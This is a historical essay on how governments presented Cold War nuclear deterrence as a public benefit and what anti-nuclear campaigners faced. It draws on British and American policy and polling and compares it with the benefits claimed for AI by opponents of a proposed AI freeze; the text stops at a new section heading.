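# Nuclear deterrence as a benefit to the public: what anti-nuclear campaigners had to overcome, and how it compares with the promised benefits of AI

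## What was nuclear deterrence, and why ask whether it benefited ordinary people?

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union built their defence policies on it during the Cold War, their rivalry from the late 1940s to about 1990, and Britain and France did the same with smaller arsenals. Movements against nuclear weapons challenged it on and off from 1945 onwards. People who want to halt the development of artificial intelligence (AI) have lately been studying those movements. In *Freeze AI!*, Lovely (2026) recommends that they copy the American nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s, and Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* calls for a walkout on 20 October 2026 to demand a freeze. Rothman (2026), a critic of such campaigners, also describes the nuclear freeze as their chosen model in *Why AI Doomers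 Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*.

One objection to the model is that anti-nuclear campaigners asked people to give up nothing they valued, whereas AI campaigners ask people to forgo something useful. People didn't use warheads in their daily lives, and if a government had scrapped its missiles overnight, the families living under their protection would have noticed no change in their routines. With AI, the people a campaigner has to persuade are often users already. Lovely, though a supporter of a freeze, notes that the public took up ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, faster than any earlier consumer software. A halt to more capable models would also deny people whatever those models could have done for them, so an opponent of the halt can always cite future cures and future income. The objection applies only to nuclear weapons, since campaigns against nuclear power stations did face an obvious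 material benefit in the electricity they sold.

Several writers make parts of this argument. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It reports a recurring criticism that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. Horowitz and Kahn, in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, complain that the nuclear analogy puts too much weight on AI in weapons and too little on its potential for prosperity and national security. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) cites two experts who find nothing in the nuclear world comparable to releasing a capability that the public can use and improve. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects superintelligent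 AI to kill everyone. In an interview on the Bankless podcast, published as *Full Transcript*, he compared AI to nuclear weapons that people could make from laundry detergent, and that "spit out gold" until they grow large enough to ignite the atmosphere, at a size nobody can calculate. He said that getting the world to hold back from such a thing is a lot harder than restraining nuclear weapons.

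These comparisons are about technologies, whereas the claim about campaigning also assumes that people will only defend what they use, which is doubtful. Cold War governments told their citizens that nuclear weapons protected them from war and conquest. Citizens who believed this had a perceived benefit, meaning a good that people believe a technology brings them, whether or not it does. Campaigners who wanted them to give up the bomb were asking a great deal. So the claim could be wrong even though ordinary people never used nuclear weapons themselves.

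Scholars of the nuclear-AI analogy have mostly studied subjects other than public persuasion. Hatz sorts the 43 works under early development, international security, international institutions and domestic safety regulation, with no heading for public persuasion. Hatz argues that the comparison is worth making even if the two cases turn out to be unlike, because finding that a nuclear method would not work for AI is itself a lesson.

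### How deterrence was meant to work

A deterrent threat differs from a defence. An anti-aircraft gun tries to stop an attack. A nuclear missile in its silo stops nothing, and works, if it works, on the mind of the person deciding whether to attack. The threat has a simple form: if you attack us, we will destroy things you value more than anything you could gain. Suppose an attacker expects a gain G from attacking and a loss L from nuclear retaliation, and puts the chance of retaliation at p. Attacking is a bad bet when

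p × L > G.

Nuclear weapons make L enormous. If L is a hundred times G, the attacker should hold back as soon as p, the chance of retaliation, exceeds one in a hundred, so even a rather doubtful threat might be enough. But if p falls to zero, no arsenal is large enough to deter an attack. The reasoning also assumes an attacker who calculates and has the facts roughly right. It does not cover a misread radar screen or a leader who would rather die than lose.

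Much of Cold War strategy was an effort to keep p up. Once deterrence has failed, carrying out the threat makes little sense, because retaliation can't save those already killed and invites another attack. A rival who sees this may conclude that the threat is a bluff, so governments visibly prepared to carry it out. They drew up target plans and kept forces on alert. The historian Susan Colbourn writes in Engelsberg Ideas' *The imbalance of terror* that the architects of NATO's strategy also fielded new weapons in the hope of convincing allies and adversaries that deterrence would hold. The United States left the decision to the president, who, as Gibbons explains, can order a launch from anywhere on Earth without anyone else's agreement. This shortens the time between an attack and the reply.

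A threat to retaliate does not deter an attacker who can destroy the retaliating force first. If a country keeps all its nuclear bombers at a few known airfields, a surprise strike could destroy them. In a crisis, both sides would feel pressure to strike early, one to avoid losing the bombers and the other to catch them on the ground. The remedy is a force that can survive a first strike, chiefly missiles on submarines that an enemy cannot find. Strategists call this a second-strike capability. When both sides have one, each can destroy the other even after the worst attack the other can mount, a condition known as mutual assured destruction.

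Under deterrence, protecting one's own cities becomes suspect, because a side that could shoot down incoming missiles might stop fearing retaliation. Meyer points out in *How to Save the World*, a study of the anti-nuclear movements, that some campaigners against antiballistic missiles wanted to preserve the deterrent value of offensive weapons, while others saw the campaign as a step towards ending the arms race.

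Under extended deterrence, also called the nuclear umbrella, a nuclear state promises to protect its allies with its own arsenal. For NATO, the alliance of the United States, Canada and a number of European states, this meant that a Soviet attack on West Germany could lead to American nuclear retaliation. Such a promise is harder to believe than a state's threat to retaliate for an attack on itself. Once Soviet missiles could reach American cities, a president who kept the promise would risk the destruction of a city like Chicago to defend one like Hamburg.

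NATO's strategy after 1967 was flexible response, a loose doctrine of escalation that its members left ambiguous to keep everyone's support. European governments hoped nuclear weapons would never be used, since any war would take place on their territory, while the Americans seemed willing to consider using them. According to Colbourn, the alliance had no clear idea how flexible response would work in practice, or whether it would work at all.

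New missiles could make the guarantee more believable to governments, but the people it was meant to protect did not all see them as a benefit. In December 1979 NATO adopted the Dual-Track Decision, a plan to station new missiles in five Western European countries after 1983 while negotiating with the Soviet Union over weapons of similar range, including the new Soviet SS-20. The governments wanted to restore confidence in the alliance's strategy, but Colbourn writes that many voters worried the decision would make nuclear war more likely.

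A state with neither its own bomb nor a nuclear ally seemed vulnerable to nuclear blackmail, the use of a nuclear threat to force concessions from a state that cannot reply in kind. The reasoning is the earlier inequality from the weaker state's point of view. The blackmailer might demand a military base or a friendlier government. Refusal risks a loss that no conventional army can prevent or match in retaliation, so giving way looks safer even if the threat is probably a bluff. The blackmailer can then make further demands without ever using the weapon.

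A wider version of this fear lay behind the argument over whether it was better to be "red or dead", meaning to live under communist rule or die in a nuclear war. A paper from the Aspen Institute (2024) connects that argument with the appeal by Albert Einstein and colleagues for governments to abolish war. The paper objects that, in practice, the appeal meant accepting whatever peaceful negotiation could achieve without even a threat of force, while Soviet troops already dominated Eastern and Central Europe.

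The blackmail argument has a gap, because the blackmailer's threat must also be credible. A government that hopes to rule a country, or trade with it, has little reason to destroy it. But people could feel safer with a bomb on their side without deciding whether such a threat was credible.

### A benefit that nobody uses

Protection from invasion is a public good, meaning that everyone in a country receives it and no one can exclude anyone else. A pacifist who marches against nuclear weapons gets as much of it as an admiral does. The usual starting point for the theory of such goods is *The Logic of Collective Action*, by the economist Mancur Olson. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) summarises the problem: each person has a reason to let others contribute, since one contribution is a burden to the giver and hardly changes the total, so too little of the good is provided unless something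 like taxation compels people to contribute. Most uses of a chatbot are private by comparison, because the person who asks is the one who sees the result, and anyone who dislikes chatbots can choose not to use them.

When deterrence succeeds, people see nothing happen. Meyer remarks that the instruments of nuclear destruction are "far distant from most lives", and that it is astonishingly easy to forget the 12,000 or so nuclear weapons in the world. If a benefit had to be felt to count, deterrence should have been easy to campaign against.

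However, people only need to believe in something to vote for it. They vote for flood barriers and armies that they hope never to see in action, and fear of an enemy can motivate them the way daily use does in other cases. According to Meyer, the first wave of public concern about the bomb lasted only a few years after 1945 because Western fear of the Soviet Union grew stronger than fear of nuclear war.

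Nuclear protection is also a public good that people cannot buy privately, so those who want it can seek it only through their vote. Someone who enjoys an AI model, by contrast, can keep using it and still vote to stop its makers from building a stronger one. The unseen benefit of deterrence may therefore have been harder for campaigners to overcome in elections than the visible benefits of AI.

An unseen benefit is also hard to disprove. If no war comes, a believer can credit the bomb, and a sceptic can only answer that perhaps nobody was going to attack. E.P. Thompson, the British historian and peace activist whom Colbourn quotes, conceded in 1980 that deterrence might very possibly have worked at one moment or another, but focused on its consequences for the societies that practised it. In a 1982 piece that Meyer reproduces at length, the columnist Russell Baker argued that people lose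 respect for an economist whose theory puts them out of work, but that nobody had yet had cause to challenge the nuclear strategists, and there would be little point in doing so after a nuclear war had killed everyone. Citizens living under a nuclear guarantee could not test it for themselves, as users of a product can, and had to rely on what others told them.

That dependence could also work against governments. Meyer finds that mass campaigns tended to arise when experts disagreed about policy and the losing side turned to the public for help. A new weapon could start such a dispute, as could a newly recognised danger such as fallout from weapons tests. When people take a benefit on trust, it may be easy to ignore and to defend in ordinary years, but they may quickly stop believing in it if they lose that trust.

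### The campaigns and what they demanded

Scientists who had helped to build the bomb began the first campaign in 1945, forming bodies such as the Federation of American Scientists to alert the public. In the late 1950s, alarm at fallout gave rise to a larger movement that called for a ban on nuclear tests. In Britain, the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND), founded in 1958, also wanted the country to give up its bomb. The next great revival followed NATO's 1979 missile decision. Some 400,000 people protested in Amsterdam in November 1981. Lawrence Freedman records that on 1 April 1983 some 70,000 protesters formed a 14-mile chain from the air base at Greenham Common, a planned site for cruise missiles, to the weapons plants at Aldermaston and Burghfield. In the United States, the defence analyst Randall Forsberg published the proposal for a nuclear freeze in 1980, and its supporters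 filled New York's Central Park on 12 June 1982. Colbourn puts the crowd at 600,000 to 700,000, and Lovely at about a million. The most recent campaign has worked through international law and produced the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, or ban treaty, which 122 states voted to adopt in 2017 and which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

Some anti-nuclear campaigns asked people to give up more than others, depending on what they demanded. Unilateral disarmament means giving up one's own nuclear weapons whatever other states do. To voters who believed in deterrence, this meant giving up the threat of retaliation while the Soviet Union kept its own, which would invite blackmail. Unilateralists could reply that an enemy has less reason to target a country without nuclear weapons or bases, and that the country's example might persuade others to disarm. British unilateralists also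 had to decide whether Britain should keep relying on American nuclear protection after scrapping its own bomb. Britain would have given up nuclear deterrence entirely only if it had given up that protection too.

Multilateral disarmament means giving up nuclear weapons only by agreement, together with other states. Believers in deterrence can accept this more easily than unilateral disarmament, at least on paper, because the danger should shrink along with the protection. The difficulty lies instead in bargaining and inspection. Each side has to satisfy itself that the other is not hiding warheads, and a government can profess support for disarmament by agreement for decades without reaching one. The nuclear freeze, a mutual halt to testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, was easier still to accept. It would have left both existing arsenals in place and each side able to retaliate,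 so a person could sign the petition and still believe every step of the theory of deterrence.

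## What were people told nuclear weapons did for them?

By the time Americans were signing the freeze petition, Western governments had spent almost thirty years telling voters what nuclear weapons did for them. Most of the promises were about safety. Ministers also said the bomb would save money and keep their country important, and in Britain they said it would let them end conscription. That last promise matters for the comparison with AI because families could see for themselves whether the government had kept it.

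### Safety and standing

Churchill (1955) gave one of the fullest early statements of the claimed benefits of nuclear weapons when, as prime minister, he asked the House of Commons to approve a defence policy built around a British hydrogen bomb. He reported a widespread belief that, without American nuclear superiority, Europe would already have become a Soviet satellite and the Iron Curtain would have reached the Channel. He offered no proof but gave no sign of doubting it.

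The speech also contained the premise of the blackmail argument. Churchill told MPs that a small quantity of plutonium, probably less than would fill the box on the table in front of him, could give "indisputable world domination" to a great power that alone possessed it. If so, a country with no such weapons on its side would have to do as it was told. *Hearts and minds* (Cohen, 2019), a study of British nuclear propaganda between 1957 and 1963, recounts how the defence correspondent of *The Times* later applied the idea to Britain's own bomb. He thought Britain was unlikely ever to use the weapon, but believed that owning it would protect the country from nuclear threats by others, for instance in the Middle East.

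The promise that there would be no third world war rested on the paradox that a more destructive weapon might make war less likely. Churchill expected the Soviet Union to have hydrogen bombs and the means to deliver them within about four years, and he thought war might become less likely once each side knew it would lose everything. The hydrogen bomb also threatened the Soviet Union's scattered population, which had felt safer than the people of a small, crowded island like Britain. Churchill admitted a large exception, which was that deterrence did not cover "lunatics or dictators in the mood of Hitler" in his last days.

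Two years later the defence minister, Duncan Sandys, conceded more. On 16 April 1957, according to Hansard (1957), the record of parliamentary debates, he told MPs that nobody could effectively defend Britain against hydrogen bombs, so the threat of nuclear retaliation was the free world's only protection against communist aggression. This was frightening for voters to hear, but it made the bomb harder to campaign against. If no other protection existed, campaigners who wanted to remove the bomb had nothing to replace it with. Ronald Reagan's 1983 missile-defence plan later challenged that premise.

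Sandys also said that nuclear disarmament by itself would be disastrous, because the Soviet Union could always maintain larger conventional forces.

British ministers also had to explain why Britain needed its own bomb when the United States had so many. Churchill's military reason was that Britain could not otherwise be sure that its allies would make the Soviet bases that threatened it most their first targets. Sandys doubted whether every future American government would "go on looking at things in quite the same way" once it had intercontinental rockets and needed European bases less. In effect, he was asking voters to pay for a national deterrent because extended deterrence might fail.

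The other reason was influence. Churchill said that British nuclear weapons would strengthen the country's voice within the free world, and Sandys quoted with approval a 1955 Labour Party resolution that said much the same. National standing is a positional benefit, meaning that it comes from being ahead of rivals and so depends on what they have. The bomb raised Britain's standing partly because most countries didn't have one.

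Officials were less confident in private. The National Archives' *British defence policy 1960* (1960) reproduces a paper that predicted a ten-year decline in Britain's material strength relative to the United States and the Soviet Union. Politicians and newspapers still reacted angrily when outsiders mentioned Britain's decline. In December 1962 the American diplomat Dean Acheson said that Britain had lost an empire and not yet found a role. According to Cohen, Prime Minister Harold Macmillan replied that insofar as Acheson had belittled the British people's resolve, he had made the same mistake as Napoleon and Hitler.

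### The New Look and cheaper security

Eisenhower became president in January 1953, in the last months of the Korean War, which cost a great deal and ended in stalemate. His administration wanted to hold back Soviet power without fighting more wars like it, while balancing the budget and lowering taxes. It decided to rely more on nuclear bombers and less on soldiers, a policy that became known as the New Look. Eisenhower approved the governing document, NSC 162/2, on 30 October 1953.

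Secretary of State John Foster Dulles explained the policy in public on 12 January 1954. The Air Force historian Herman Wolk sets out the reasoning in *The “New Look”* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2003). If the enemy could choose where and how to fight, the United States would have to prepare for war in the Arctic and the tropics, by land, sea and air, with old weapons and new ones. If it threatened to retaliate by means and at places of its own choosing, it could buy the forces that suited it. Dulles called this "more basic security at less cost". He said the alternative was military spending so vast that it led to "practical bankruptcy" (*Massive Retaliation*, Air & Space Forces Magazine).

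The forces shrank after the Korean War, but not to their prewar size. By Wolk's figures, the United States had fewer than 1.5 million people in uniform on the eve of the war and more than 3.6 million at the wartime peak in 1953. The number averaged 2.8 million between the end of the war and the Vietnam build-up in 1965. The country kept almost twice as many troops under the New Look as it had before Korea.

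Forces would have been cut after the fighting ended under any strategy, so the bomb explains only part of the fall. It better explains which forces shrank. The official history, *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy, 1953-1954* (Watson, 1998), describes the New Look as a shift towards atomic striking power at the expense of balanced conventional forces, with fewer men and units and more firepower. The Army took most of the cuts, going from about 1.5 million soldiers in 1953 to about 1.1 million in 1955. Young Americans still faced military service, since the draft continued until 1973.

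Some of the strongest objections came from inside the armed forces. General Matthew Ridgway, the Army's chief of staff, argued when he retired in June 1955 that the Soviet Union would eventually match American nuclear strength. It could then create crises in which neither side dared use the weapons, and the United States, having saved money on ordinary forces, would not have enough of them to respond. The Office of the Chief of Military History's *The Army and the New Look* quotes him as saying that the means available for such conflicts were merely "by-products or leftovers" from preparations for general war.

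### The 1957 White Paper and the end of conscription

Britain offered its citizens a benefit they could feel more directly, the end of National Service, which required young men to spend two years in the forces. In a White Paper, or statement of government policy, published in April 1957, Sandys proposed to stop the call-up in 1960 and release the last conscripts in 1962. The forces would shrink from about 700,000 people to about 375,000 volunteers.

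Macmillan told the Commons that, short of general disarmament, "ending conscription must depend on the acceptance of nuclear weapons". Norman Gibbs, an Oxford professor of the history of war, quotes the remark in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Behind Britain's New Defense Policy* (1957) and also gives the spending figures. The defence estimates for 1956-57 were £1,600 million and would have risen to £1,700 million the next year under the old plans. Sandys cut the next year's figure to £1,483 million, and some tax concessions had already followed. The larger saving was in manpower, and Gibbs expected no vast financial savings in later years because new weapons were expensive to develop and build.

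An earlier official paper in The National Archives' *National Service* gave two reasons for conscription: the army needed men for its Cold War commitments and a trained reserve for a major war. Hydrogen bombs weakened the case for the reserve, since ministers expected such a war to be short and overwhelming. They did much less to reduce the need for troops abroad, such as the soldiers who faced rioters in Cyprus in 1956. The National Army Museum traces National Service to the demands of a shrinking empire, the occupation of Germany and Japan, and the loss of the Indian Army in 1947.

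To end conscription, Sandys had to ask the army to do less. He planned to cut the British Army of the Rhine, the force in West Germany, from 77,000 to 64,000 within a year, and Gibbs reports an assumption that it would fall to 50,000 by 1960. The government claimed that tactical nuclear weapons, meant for use on the battlefield, made up for the cuts in Germany. Elsewhere it reduced garrisons and proposed to fly in reinforcements from Britain when trouble started.

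Politicians were also moving towards abolishing National Service before the White Paper. According to Hansard (1956), Labour proposed in July 1956 that the last call-up should take place in December 1958. Iain Macleod, the minister responsible for National Service, rejected the idea as impractical. When Labour reminded him of this in 1957, he replied that volunteers could never have filled the forces of 450,000 discussed earlier, but might fill forces of 375,000. His answer suggests that ending the call-up depended mainly on the size of the forces Britain was trying to keep. Labour's proposal doesn't show that Britain could have managed without the bomb, though, because the party's leaders also supported making it.

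On the second day of the 1957 debate, an MP argued that either the savings were real, in which case Britain had ceased to be an imperial power, or they were bogus (Hansard, 1957). Experience in other countries also suggests that the bomb was not decisive in ending conscription. The United States had the largest arsenal in the West and kept its draft, and France went on conscripting for more than three decades after its first nuclear test in 1960. Nuclear weapons gave Macmillan's government a respectable reason to accept a smaller army, but pressure on the budget and the retreat from empire probably contributed at least as much to the reduction.

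Voters didn't need to work out whether the bomb had really made it possible to end conscription, because their prime minister had told them that it had. When CND began in 1958, parents of teenage boys could reasonably wonder whether unilateral disarmament would bring conscription back. Being spared the call-up was a private and very noticeable benefit, of the kind that nuclear weapons supposedly never offered. But it didn't last as a political asset. By 1983 no British man under forty had done National Service, and few can have credited the bomb for that.

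### Jobs

In 1957 ministers recommended the new policy because it would employ fewer people in defence. According to Gibbs, the official forecast for the next twelve months was about 5,000 fewer jobs in the royal ordnance factories, 15,000 fewer on military aircraft and 7,000 fewer on naval contracts. There were some 60,000 vacancies in engineering and metalworking, and the government expected civilian firms to hire the displaced workers. When Emrys Hughes, a Labour MP, interrupted Sandys to ask about redundant workers, Sandys answered that he saw little to fear while the economy was expanding. In February 1958 he reported that the number of people serving in the forces or supporting them had fallen by about 150,000 in a year (Hansard, 1958).

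Ministers were already thinking privately about jobs. In *The Aircraft Industry* (1957), a secret Cabinet memorandum from July of that year, the Minister of Supply expressed concern about aircraft manufacturers because they supplied the means of delivering the deterrent and had become an industry "of considerable economic consequence".

The promise of jobs mattered most in the few towns that built the weapons. The shipyard at Barrow-in-Furness, in north-west England, employed more than 10,000 people in the 1980s and won the work of building submarines for Trident, the American missile system that Britain had chosen for its next deterrent. At the 1983 election, when Labour promised to cancel Trident, Barrow's voters replaced their Labour MP with a Conservative. Labour lost seats all over the country that year, so the shipyard alone does not explain the result.

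Trade unions had to balance such jobs against their members' other views. The Transport and General Workers' Union, Britain's largest, backed unilateral disarmament under Frank Cousins from 1959. Its successor, Unite, still opposed Trident in principle in 2016, but would not support scrapping it without guarantees for the workers who depended on it. The GMB, another union with members in the yards, campaigned openly for renewal. These workers were a small part of the electorate, but their wages gave them a more personal reason to organise than the protection everyone shared. They could also say exactly what they would lose if Britain disarmed.

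### How governments put the case

In 1957 Macmillan put Charles Hill, a Cabinet minister, in charge of co-ordinating government information. According to Cohen, Hill put more resources into briefing political journalists and rebutting critics. The government also hired a private company to make films about civil defence, the measures meant to help civilians survive an attack.

Hill had a sympathetic press. Three groups controlled 67 per cent of newspaper circulation in 1961, and their papers mostly supported a British bomb. The Conservative *Daily Mail* told readers in 1959 that Britain could destroy the 20 biggest cities in the Soviet Union. The *Daily Mirror*, which backed Labour and sold about 4.5 million copies a day, called the balance of terror the best hope of an uneasy peace until the arms race ended. There is little reason to think editors needed much persuading. *The Times* came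 out against an independent British deterrent in the early 1960s, and the *Mirror* gave a column to an MP who thought the deterrent insignificant. The Spectator (1958) credited the Western hydrogen bomb with keeping the peace, but in the same article warned of accidental war and blamed the government for public alarm.

In a radio address in March 1954, excerpted in Alpha History's *Richard Nixon on US military strategy (1954)*, Vice-President Nixon said that trying to be strong everywhere had left the country not strong enough anywhere. He said the Kremlin planned to destroy the United States by drawing it into little wars around the world. He thus presented a budget decision as a way to outwit the enemy. The next month, in *Radio and Television Address to the American People*, Eisenhower (1954) spoke from the White House about the nation's strength and its fears.

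By 1981 the British government was making a more sophisticated argument. Its annual defence statement included a short essay, "Nuclear Weapons and Preventing War", by Michael Quinlan, a senior official at the Ministry of Defence. Quinlan reasoned that nobody could disinvent nuclear weapons and that a conventional war between East and West was the most likely way for a nuclear war to begin, so the aim had to be to prevent any war between them. Because he set out his reasoning, readers could dispute each step and did not have to take the conclusion on trust.

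Civil-defence advice was much harder to reconcile with the rest of the case. Ministers had said that Britain could not be defended, yet they went on telling householders how to protect themselves. When an MP raised this contradiction in February 1959, the home secretary replied that much could still be done to reduce the effects of an attack (Hansard, 1959). Grant (2008), in *Home Defence and the Sandys Defence White Paper, 1957*, finds that the White Paper had already muddled the message by stressing the destructive power of the hydrogen bomb without justifying cuts in civil defence. Critics seized on its admission that there was no defence.

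Governments persisted with civil defence partly because they thought it made deterrence more acceptable. Laucht (2018), in *The Politics of the Unknown*, cites Grant's view that civil defence in the 1950s and 1960s was a façade, intended to calm fears that might have endangered support for the British bomb. Arnold (2014), in *British Civil Defence Policy in Response to the Threat of Nuclear Attack*, identifies humanitarian and insurance purposes as well as political and deterrent ones. Eisenhower openly defended civil defence as a deterrent in a State of the Union message, quoted in OnTheIssues' *Dwight Eisenhower in Pres. Eisenhower's State of the Union speeches*, arguing that an enemy was less likely to attack a country that had prepared to withstand an attack.

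The best-known British advice was a booklet called *Protect and Survive*. Officials devised the campaign in secret in the mid-1970s, and the Thatcher government put the booklet on sale in 1980 after its contents had leaked. It told families to build an "inner refuge" at home from doors and sandbags. The advice might have helped some people far from an explosion, but it also encouraged everyone to imagine what would happen in their own homes if deterrence failed. E.P. Thompson responded with a pamphlet called *Protest and Survive*.

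### Secrecy and smears

Governments also withheld information that people needed to judge these promises. In the 1955 speech, Churchill acknowledged that he had asked the BBC not to broadcast discussions of the hydrogen bomb, for fear of panic, and said that the broadcasters had agreed very willingly. According to Airminded's *The H-bomber will always get through*, the secret Strath Report estimated that same year that ten hydrogen bombs could cause 12 million civilian casualties. Civil-defence measures that might save many of those people would cost £2 billion, more than a year's entire defence budget. Voters heard that no complete defence existed, but not the casualty estimate or the cost of a serious attempt to protect them.

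Cohen documents further restrictions under Macmillan. Officials used D Notices, which asked editors not to publish material on security grounds, to limit coverage of the American Thor missiles based in Britain. The government stopped one of its members, Lord Hailsham, from staging a parliamentary debate on fallout, and prevented CND from obtaining civil-defence literature that was available to the public. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the government did not tell the press or the public that British nuclear bombers were on a high state of readiness. There were ordinary military reasons for secrecy about bombers and missile sites, but it is difficult to find one for withholding the civil-defence literature from CND.

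In the early 1980s the Thatcher government first tried to ignore the peace movement and then had to explain its policies at length, according to LSE's *How did the UK Government respond to peace activism?*. Meanwhile, members of the Conservative Party set up two groups to attack CND, Youth for Multilateral Disarmament and the Coalition for Peace through Security. Some of their material addressed the consequences of disarmament. After Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983, a Youth for Multilateral Disarmament poster warned that people who would fire on an unarmed plane would bomb an unarmed Britain, which is a weak inference. Other material attacked the campaigners themselves. Another of the group's posters showed Stalin holding a mask, to suggest that the peace movement was a Soviet front, and the Coalition produced a leaflet titled "Communists, Neutralists, Defeatists".

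In March 1983 the defence secretary, Michael Heseltine, created a unit within the Ministry of Defence called Defence Secretariat 19 to counter CND's arguments on nuclear policy. Two years later Cathy Massiter, a former officer of the security service MI5, alleged in a television documentary that MI5 had given the unit information about the left-wing connections of CND's leaders. Ministries normally explain their policies to voters, but the critics' political affiliations had no bearing on whether deterrence worked.

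## Did people believe nuclear weapons kept them safe?

From the first weeks of the nuclear age, pollsters asked people whether nuclear weapons kept them safe. In most British polls that asked directly, more people accepted the claim than rejected it, though their answers to other questions are often hard to reconcile with it. *Attitudes to Nuclear Defence* (Coward, 1987), a doctoral thesis at the University of Bradford, collected four decades of British results, mostly from Gallup polls. The record has long gaps because pollsters asked about nuclear weapons mainly when the subject was in the news.

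### Britain during the Cold War

In August 1945, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, Gallup asked whether it made wars more or less likely. Fifty-two per cent said less likely, 12 per cent said more likely and 21 per cent said it made no difference. In October 1949, after the first Soviet test, Gallup asked the same question about Russia's bomb, and 35 per cent said it made war more likely and 22 per cent less likely. People seem to have trusted the United States more than the bomb itself. In April 1954, 52 per cent still thought the bomb made war less likely, but 26 per cent thought it made war more likely, about twice the share in 1945. When Churchill presented his case for a British hydrogen bomb the following year, many voters already believed that the bomb made war less likely.

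Gallup later asked whether it was best for Britain's own security to have nuclear weapons "here". In November 1979, 65 per cent said it was. In February 1983, after more than two years of protest against cruise missiles, 66 per cent said it was and 25 per cent said it was best not to have them.

This belief held up while people were becoming more frightened. In April 1963 only 16 per cent thought a nuclear war was likely at some time, and by February 1983 the figure was 49 per cent. Over roughly the same period, the share who were very worried about a world war with nuclear weapons rose from 12 to 28 per cent. These fears are compatible with support for the bomb, since someone who thinks a war is coming may want it all the more.

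In April 1983 Gallup asked whether Britain's possession of nuclear weapons increased or decreased the risk of a nuclear attack on the country. Forty-one per cent said it decreased the risk and 35 per cent said it increased it, a much narrower margin than on the security question two months earlier. Gallup did not ask people to explain their answers, but some may have thought that the bomb improved Britain's security by protecting it from invasion or nuclear blackmail, even though it also made the country a target.

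People also distinguished between British and American weapons. In the British Social Attitudes survey, which began in 1983, 60 per cent of respondents said that having "our own independent nuclear missiles" made Britain safer, and 29 per cent said it made the country less safe. Only 38 per cent felt safer with American missiles in Britain, and 48 per cent felt less safe.

Coward attributes the difference mainly to control. In February 1983, 89 per cent wanted Britain and the United States to hold the key to the cruise missiles jointly, and in April 1984, 65 per cent did not trust the American government to ask Britain before launching nuclear weapons from British soil. As early as June 1967, 69 per cent had disapproved of the idea of Britain giving up its atom bomb and relying on the United States. Most of the public seems to have shared Sandys's doubt about future American governments.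 There was also a military reason to prefer the British missiles, because they were on submarines, while the American ones were going to bases in known locations.

The answers varied most when pollsters mentioned what the policy involved. In May 1983, 62 per cent said they would prefer a defence policy that did not rely on nuclear weapons. If the same people had answered both this question and February's security question, and none had changed their minds, at least 28 per cent would have said both that nuclear weapons were best for Britain's security and that they would rather not rely on them. Coward suspects that some were describing an ideal world rather than endorsing disarmament. A year later, 50 per cent opposed and 39 per cent supported a defence policy that "depends on the possible use of nuclear weapons". Britain already had that policy, and Coward wonders how many respondents knew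 it. Many people apparently wanted Britain to have the bomb but did not want a policy that depended on possibly using it, although deterrence requires an enemy to believe that it might be used.

### Giving up the bomb alone, or together

From 1958 Gallup regularly asked whether people would approve if Britain gave up its hydrogen bombs even if other countries did not. Approval started at 22 per cent, reached 33 per cent in May 1960 and fell to 21 per cent in October 1961, just after the Soviet Union had resumed nuclear testing. Two months later it was 31 per cent. In the 1980s it ranged from 20 per cent in May 1983 to 34 per cent in January 1987. In almost thirty years of Gallup polls using this question, no more than about a third of the public supported unilateral disarmament, and opponents always outnumbered supporters.

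Support could be much lower or much higher when the question was worded differently. *Bruce's Tribe*, which Rai wrote for the pacifist paper *Peace News*, lists 24 British polls from 1954 to 2015. A selection from the list shows how much the answers varied.

| Date | Pollster | What people agreed with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1963 | Butler and Stokes | Britain should have "nothing to do with nuclear weapons under any circumstances" | 15% |
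| July 1963 | NOP | Britain should give up its independent deterrent | 24% |
| October 1981 | MORI | Britain should get rid of nuclear weapons "even if other countries keep theirs" | 23% |
| July 2006 | ICM, for CND | Britain should not replace its nuclear weapons (after hearing that this would cost as much as about 1,000 schools) | 59% |
| July 2009 | ICM, for *The Guardian* | Britain should no longer have a deterrent (the alternative was a new system) | 54% |
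| September 2009 | ComRes, for *The Independent* | The government should scrap Trident, given the state of the country's finances | 58% |
| September 2009 | YouGov | Britain should give up nuclear weapons completely (one of several options) | 23% |

The polls from 2009 are the most instructive, because they were taken only a few weeks apart and public opinion is unlikely to have moved 35 points in that time. ICM offered a choice between a new system and no deterrent, so anyone who wanted something cheaper had no way to say so. ComRes mentioned the public finances a year after the banking crisis. YouGov offered several policies and did not mention money, and support fell to about the level Gallup had found in 1958.

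Poll results also varied when the wording barely changed. In Rai's list, Gallup found 33 per cent in favour of giving up reliance on nuclear weapons whatever other countries decided in August 1986, and 44 per cent in September, when it asked almost the same question. Coward gives 29 per cent for a similar question in December. Many people probably had no settled opinion and made one up when asked.

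Rai took the earlier figures from a 1989 study by the political scientist Hugh Berrington, who called public attitudes "fluid, ambivalent and contradictory", as Peace News reports. Berrington saw no reason for unilateralists to despair or for their opponents to be complacent. Peace News is more hopeful, concluding that at least a fifth of the public has always been solidly unilateralist and that a large middle group would be fairly easy to persuade. The first claim is roughly right, since unilateralist support fell below 20 per cent in only three of the 24 polls, although there is no way to tell from the polls whether it was the same fifth each time. The second claim is more doubtful, because people who change their answer when a pollster mentions schools can presumably change it back when a politician mentions the Soviet Union.

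Support for disarming by agreement was far higher. Coward reports that in polls in February 1955, 87 per cent of respondents in France, 85 per cent in West Germany, 80 per cent in Italy and 71 per cent in Britain approved of an East-West agreement to ban the manufacture of all atomic weapons. All four governments depended on nuclear deterrence, and the British poll was taken the month before Churchill's speech.

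People could approve of such an agreement without giving anything up, and many did not expect to see one. In the same month only 31 per cent in Britain thought an agreement on atomic disarmament was likely within five or six years, and the same share thought it unlikely. Later polls found the French and Italians willing to ban nuclear weapons before agreeing on inspection, while the British agreed with the American government that inspection should be settled first.

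Still, the gap in support between mutual and unilateral disarmament is too large for wording to explain. It is also what one would expect from people who believed in deterrence, since a mutual ban would remove the enemy's bomb along with their own.

### Americans expected to die in a nuclear war

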